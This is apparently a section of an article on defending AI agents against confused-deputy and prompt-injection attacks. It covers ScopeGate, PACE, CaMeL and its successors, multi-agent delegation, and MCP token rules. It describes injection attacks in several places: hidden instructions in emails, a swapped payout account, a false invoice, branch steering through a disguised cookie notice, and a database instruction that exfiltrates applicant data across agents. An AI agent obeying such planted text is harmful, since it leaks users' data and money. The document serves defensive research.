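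In the notation of the three-set test, a control on the agent can shrink *R*₁(*s*), but never below *R*₀(*s*), because the attacker can always ignore the agent. An ideal control would remove every escalation in *E*(*s*) and keep every service the rules grant. Real controls usually miss some attacks and break some services, so researchers tend to report both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

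### Using the requester's permissions

One control is to run each request with the permissions of whoever made it. If the company server sent Ana's salary query under her own login instead of the service account, the database would refuse it. It would also refuse salary queries from the malware and the laptop's administrator, since both make their requests as Ana.

Ana would also lose her payroll totals, because her login can't read those either. The company could restore them by letting her login read only totals. But she could still work out her manager's pay by subtracting one permitted total from another.

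The database also needs proof of whom the agent is acting for. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) recommends OAuth Token Exchange, one standard for providing this proof, as part of a larger design. A token service exchanges the user's token, a temporary credential, for a new one that records who delegated to whom and lets the agent act on the user's behalf.

None of this stops the outsider or the GitHub attacker, because neither is the requester. The control would have worked better for the customer-service agent that Zenity Labs attacked, because the stranger who emailed it was also the requester, and his permissions wouldn't have covered the customer database.

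### Separate agents for users who distrust each other

An agent that respects each requester's permissions may still remember what other people told it. If Ana and Ben share an assistant, Ben may be able to ask it about Ana's conversations. Giving each of them a separate agent, as OpenClaw advises for people who don't trust one another, takes those conversations out of *R*₁(Ben).

The separation has to include the agents' memories, their stored credentials and the accounts they run under. If both agents can use the salary service account, Ben can get Ana's salary from his own agent. If both run under one account on one machine, he may be able to have his agent open her agent's notes. Separating the agents does not protect against the outsider's email to Ana, but it limits what the outsider can steal through any one agent.

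### Checking every call

A company can also check each tool call, including its argument values, against rules that the model cannot change. Mellafe Zuvic found that LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit do not perform this check by default.

The audit used specific versions of the public code and traced what happens after the model requests a call. A check counted only if it would refuse an unauthorized call before the tool acted. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the format of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can add a human approval step, which is off by default, or attach callbacks, but the callbacks only observe the call and can't reliably block it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes along whatever arguments the model supplied. Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph by running a scripted agent, and about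 CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting their code.

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, is a short program that sits between the model and the tools and doesn't use a language model. It has five stages:

1. Scope: the operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Authorization: every restricted argument, such as a payout account, must have a value that the operator has approved.
3. Money ceiling: a payment must be an ordinary number between zero and the operator's limit.
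4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, a call that changes something must come with a trusted key identifying the request, which makes it harder to repeat a payment.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses any call that hasn't passed all the other stages, including one that causes an error.

The second stage rejects the attacker's payout account, which LangChain accepted in the earlier demonstration, because the operator has approved only the merchant's own account. This protection would not work if the agent could edit the list of approved accounts.

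In the first test, ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized calls that Mellafe Zuvic had constructed, some with look-alike letters, invisible characters or misspelled tool names. An earlier prototype had let one through, with an amount of NaN ("not a number"). NaN is never greater than anything, so the prototype's check didn't treat the amount as over the limit.

In the second test, the AI model GLM-5.2 attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorized calls and allowed its two legitimate ones. The other nine attempts were malformed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls from two other models.

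These are small tests by ScopeGate's own developer, with simulated payments. Even if the 29 attempts were independent, a true bypass rate of nearly 10% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. Mellafe Zuvic says that neither result of zero bypasses proves that a bypass is impossible, and leaves longer attacks, timing attacks and attacks on the policy itself to future work. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's remote server may perform checks that the toolkit does not.

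A better reason to trust ScopeGate is that it is short and follows fixed rules, so an engineer can read it and tell what it will allow. Writing a good policy for it is harder. A shop knows its own payout account, and Ana's company can limit salary queries to totals, but nobody can list every address Ana might need to email. ScopeGate also checks calls one at a time, so it would allow the two totals that together reveal her manager's pay. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

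### Passing explicit capabilities

A capability is a reference that identifies something and carries the right to use it. If Tymshare's compiler had used capabilities, a customer would have given it a capability for the output file instead of a file name. Customers would not have held a capability for the billing file, so they could not have made the compiler write debugging output there.

An agent built this way would start each task with only the capabilities the task needs. If Ana asked for a summary of her mail, the assistant would get a capability to read her inbox, but none to run commands, send messages or query salaries. If the outsider's paragraph then led the model to try to run a command, the attempt would fail because the assistant lacked that capability.

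*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the capabilities an agent needs from the user's authenticated request. Each capability specifies a purpose, a resource, permitted arguments, a budget, an expiry and a limit on how far the agent can delegate it. The program that creates these capabilities reads only the user's request, so text the model generates later cannot add or widen a capability. PACE also tracks possible paths from untrusted content to unsafe actions.

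Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. It lowered the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by at most three percentage points. An attacker that adapted to PACE's refusals reached none of 30 forbidden targets. But Li and colleagues proved their strongest guarantees for a stricter version that they did not test. Their proofs don't fully cover the version they tested, because it can restore some calls after first proposing to block them.

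### Attacks that capabilities miss

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack. Capabilities stop an attacker from choosing which protected location the deputy writes to, because the attacker can't hand over a capability they don't have. But the attacker may still influence what the deputy writes using its own capability. For example, an attacker who controls the text that a web server writes to a database can corrupt the database without holding a capability for it.

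Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities do prevent all such attacks under certain restrictions. Roughly, the deputy must never get a capability for anything the attacker wants to change and can't change directly. They admit that this makes their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. Ana's assistant would break the rule as soon as she let it add clients' meetings to her calendar.

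Rajani and colleagues then consider tracking where data came from. Each value gets a label showing the least trusted source that influenced it. If the program uses the value to choose between two actions, whatever it writes as a result gets the label too. The system blocks the program from writing a value influenced by the attacker to a location that the attacker couldn't change directly, unless the programmer has endorsed that step. They prove that this prevents every attack their definition covers. But it also blocks some harmless programs, such as one that copies data from a less trusted location when no attacker is involved.

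### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind applied this kind of tracking to agents in CaMeL, which they published in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes how CaMeL would handle a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

CaMeL uses two language models, an idea Willison had proposed in 2023. The privileged model sees the user's request but never the notes. The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools. They work together like this:

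1. The privileged model writes a short program to fetch the notes, have the quarantined model extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each result without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and passes these labels on to anything derived from the value.
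4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy may allow an email only to a trusted address and otherwise refuse it or ask the user.

The privileged model writes its program before any model reads the notes, so an instruction hidden in them can't add a step. Willison's original design had only this protection, and the DeepMind researchers found a gap in it. An attacker who could edit the notes could replace Bob's address with their own, and the agent would follow the correct plan but send the document to the attacker. The labels and the policy are meant to prevent this.

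When Ana asks for a summary of her mail, CaMeL's program would read the messages, summarize them and display the result. That program contains no shell command, so the outsider's paragraph can't cause one to run. CaMeL does less to stop Ana from getting her manager's salary, because it treats her request as trusted. To stop her, the company would have to label individual salaries as data she may not read, and check that label before showing her an answer.

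### CaMeL's results and successors

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, Slack and travel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's initial completion rate as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported a run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *SecureClaw* adapted CaMeL, a competing system, for this comparison and may not have gotten the best performance from it.

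*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The paper also describes gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In one example, a variable starts out true, and the program sets it to false unless an account balance is above a threshold. If the balance is above the threshold, the program never touches the variable, so CaMeL doesn't label it as secret, even though its value reveals something about the balance. A later step can use that value to decide whether to send an email. An outsider can't write this program, but the example shows that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak.

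Garby and colleagues built a successor to CaMeL whose interpreter has machine-checked proofs about how information flows through it. On the banking tasks, with enforcement always on, the new system performed about as well as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

CaMeLoT (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any tool runs. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might analyze an alert at length and detect only at the last step that it lacks approval. CaMeLoT can detect the missing approval step at the start and prompt the privileged model to add it, but it sometimes rejects safe programs because it checks paths that could never occur.

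An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to plan for in advance, because it has to react to whatever appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write programs with many branches for the situations that might arise. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

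### Permissions that the task needs

The outsider can still do harm if Ana's request needs the permission he wants to misuse. Suppose she asks the assistant to pay the invoices in her inbox. It needs permission to make payments, and it has to take the account numbers from the emails. Without policy checks, CaMeL would follow the plan and pay the outsider's false invoice.

A rule that only approved suppliers can receive money would stop that payment, but it would also block the first payment to any new supplier. The assistant could ask Ana to approve each new one, but that risks approval fatigue. Willison notes that the CaMeL paper acknowledges both this danger and the work of writing and maintaining the policies. The rule would not stop an approved supplier from billing for work it hadn't done, though that supplier could try the same fraud on Ana without an agent.

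Foerster and colleagues describe a related attack, branch steering, in which an attacker gets the agent to take a harmful path that is already in its plan. For example, a browsing agent's plan may include a branch for closing cookie notices. If an advertisement is disguised as a cookie notice, the agent can click it and open the attacker's website without any change to the plan. Policies are less useful here because a click at a particular point on the screen can mean almost anything. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first, but they designed attacks against both defenses and consider any such defense probabilistic.

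### Delegation between agents

A system can also lose track of where text came from when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents, each protected by CaMeL without data policies. The orchestrator agent's task was to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. It got the information from a database agent, summarized it and told a notification agent to send the message.

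The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user, so it wrote a program that sent the Slack message and emailed the data to the attacker.

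Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent, any tool returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass the results of one call into the next, some user request will let that data change another agent's plan. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instruction, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output. The data travels separately with its labels.

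The test used a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
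| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Putting CaMeL in each agent produced most of the improvement, but every attack that still succeeded had crossed from one agent to another in this way. No attack in this set succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, but other attacks might.

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. All of these tests ran without data policies, so they don't measure how well multi-CaMeL would protect the contents of a permitted message or how many more tasks would fail with the policies on.

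Agents can also pass on too much authority. Dantuluri and Sundi propose that whenever one agent delegates to another, a broker should issue a new token that can only narrow the permissions of the old one. The token expires quickly and works only for the agent that received it, and the broker checks it before every call. In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all of them with a copy of the main agent's credential, but an average of only 1.5 with a narrowed token.

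The size of that reduction mostly reflects how narrow the simulated tasks were, and the researchers' company sells a product based on the same principles. But a token that let the notification agent only send Julie a Slack message could have stopped the theft of the applicants' data. The agent's attempt to email an outsider would have failed even after the planted instruction changed its plan. The system would have to set that limit from the user's request, since a limit based on the database's contents could allow the attacker's address.

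The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* addresses part of this problem. It warns that attackers can exploit proxy servers, which relay an agent's requests to another service, as confused deputies. One danger is that a server accepts a token meant for a different service, or forwards the token it received. The next service may wrongly assume that the server has checked the token.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires an agent's software to specify which server it wants a token for, and requires each server to check that the token was issued for that server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) says that this version turned lessons from earlier confused-deputy failures into firm requirements.

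These rules make it harder to reuse a token on the wrong server. But according to Dantuluri and Sundi, the protocol doesn't narrow authority each time one agent delegates to another, or record whom a chain of agents is acting for. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and advises servers that communicate directly with the agent on the same machine not to use its authorization system. A server that Ana's assistant starts on her laptop may therefore run with all the permissions of her account, even if remote servers check their tokens carefully.
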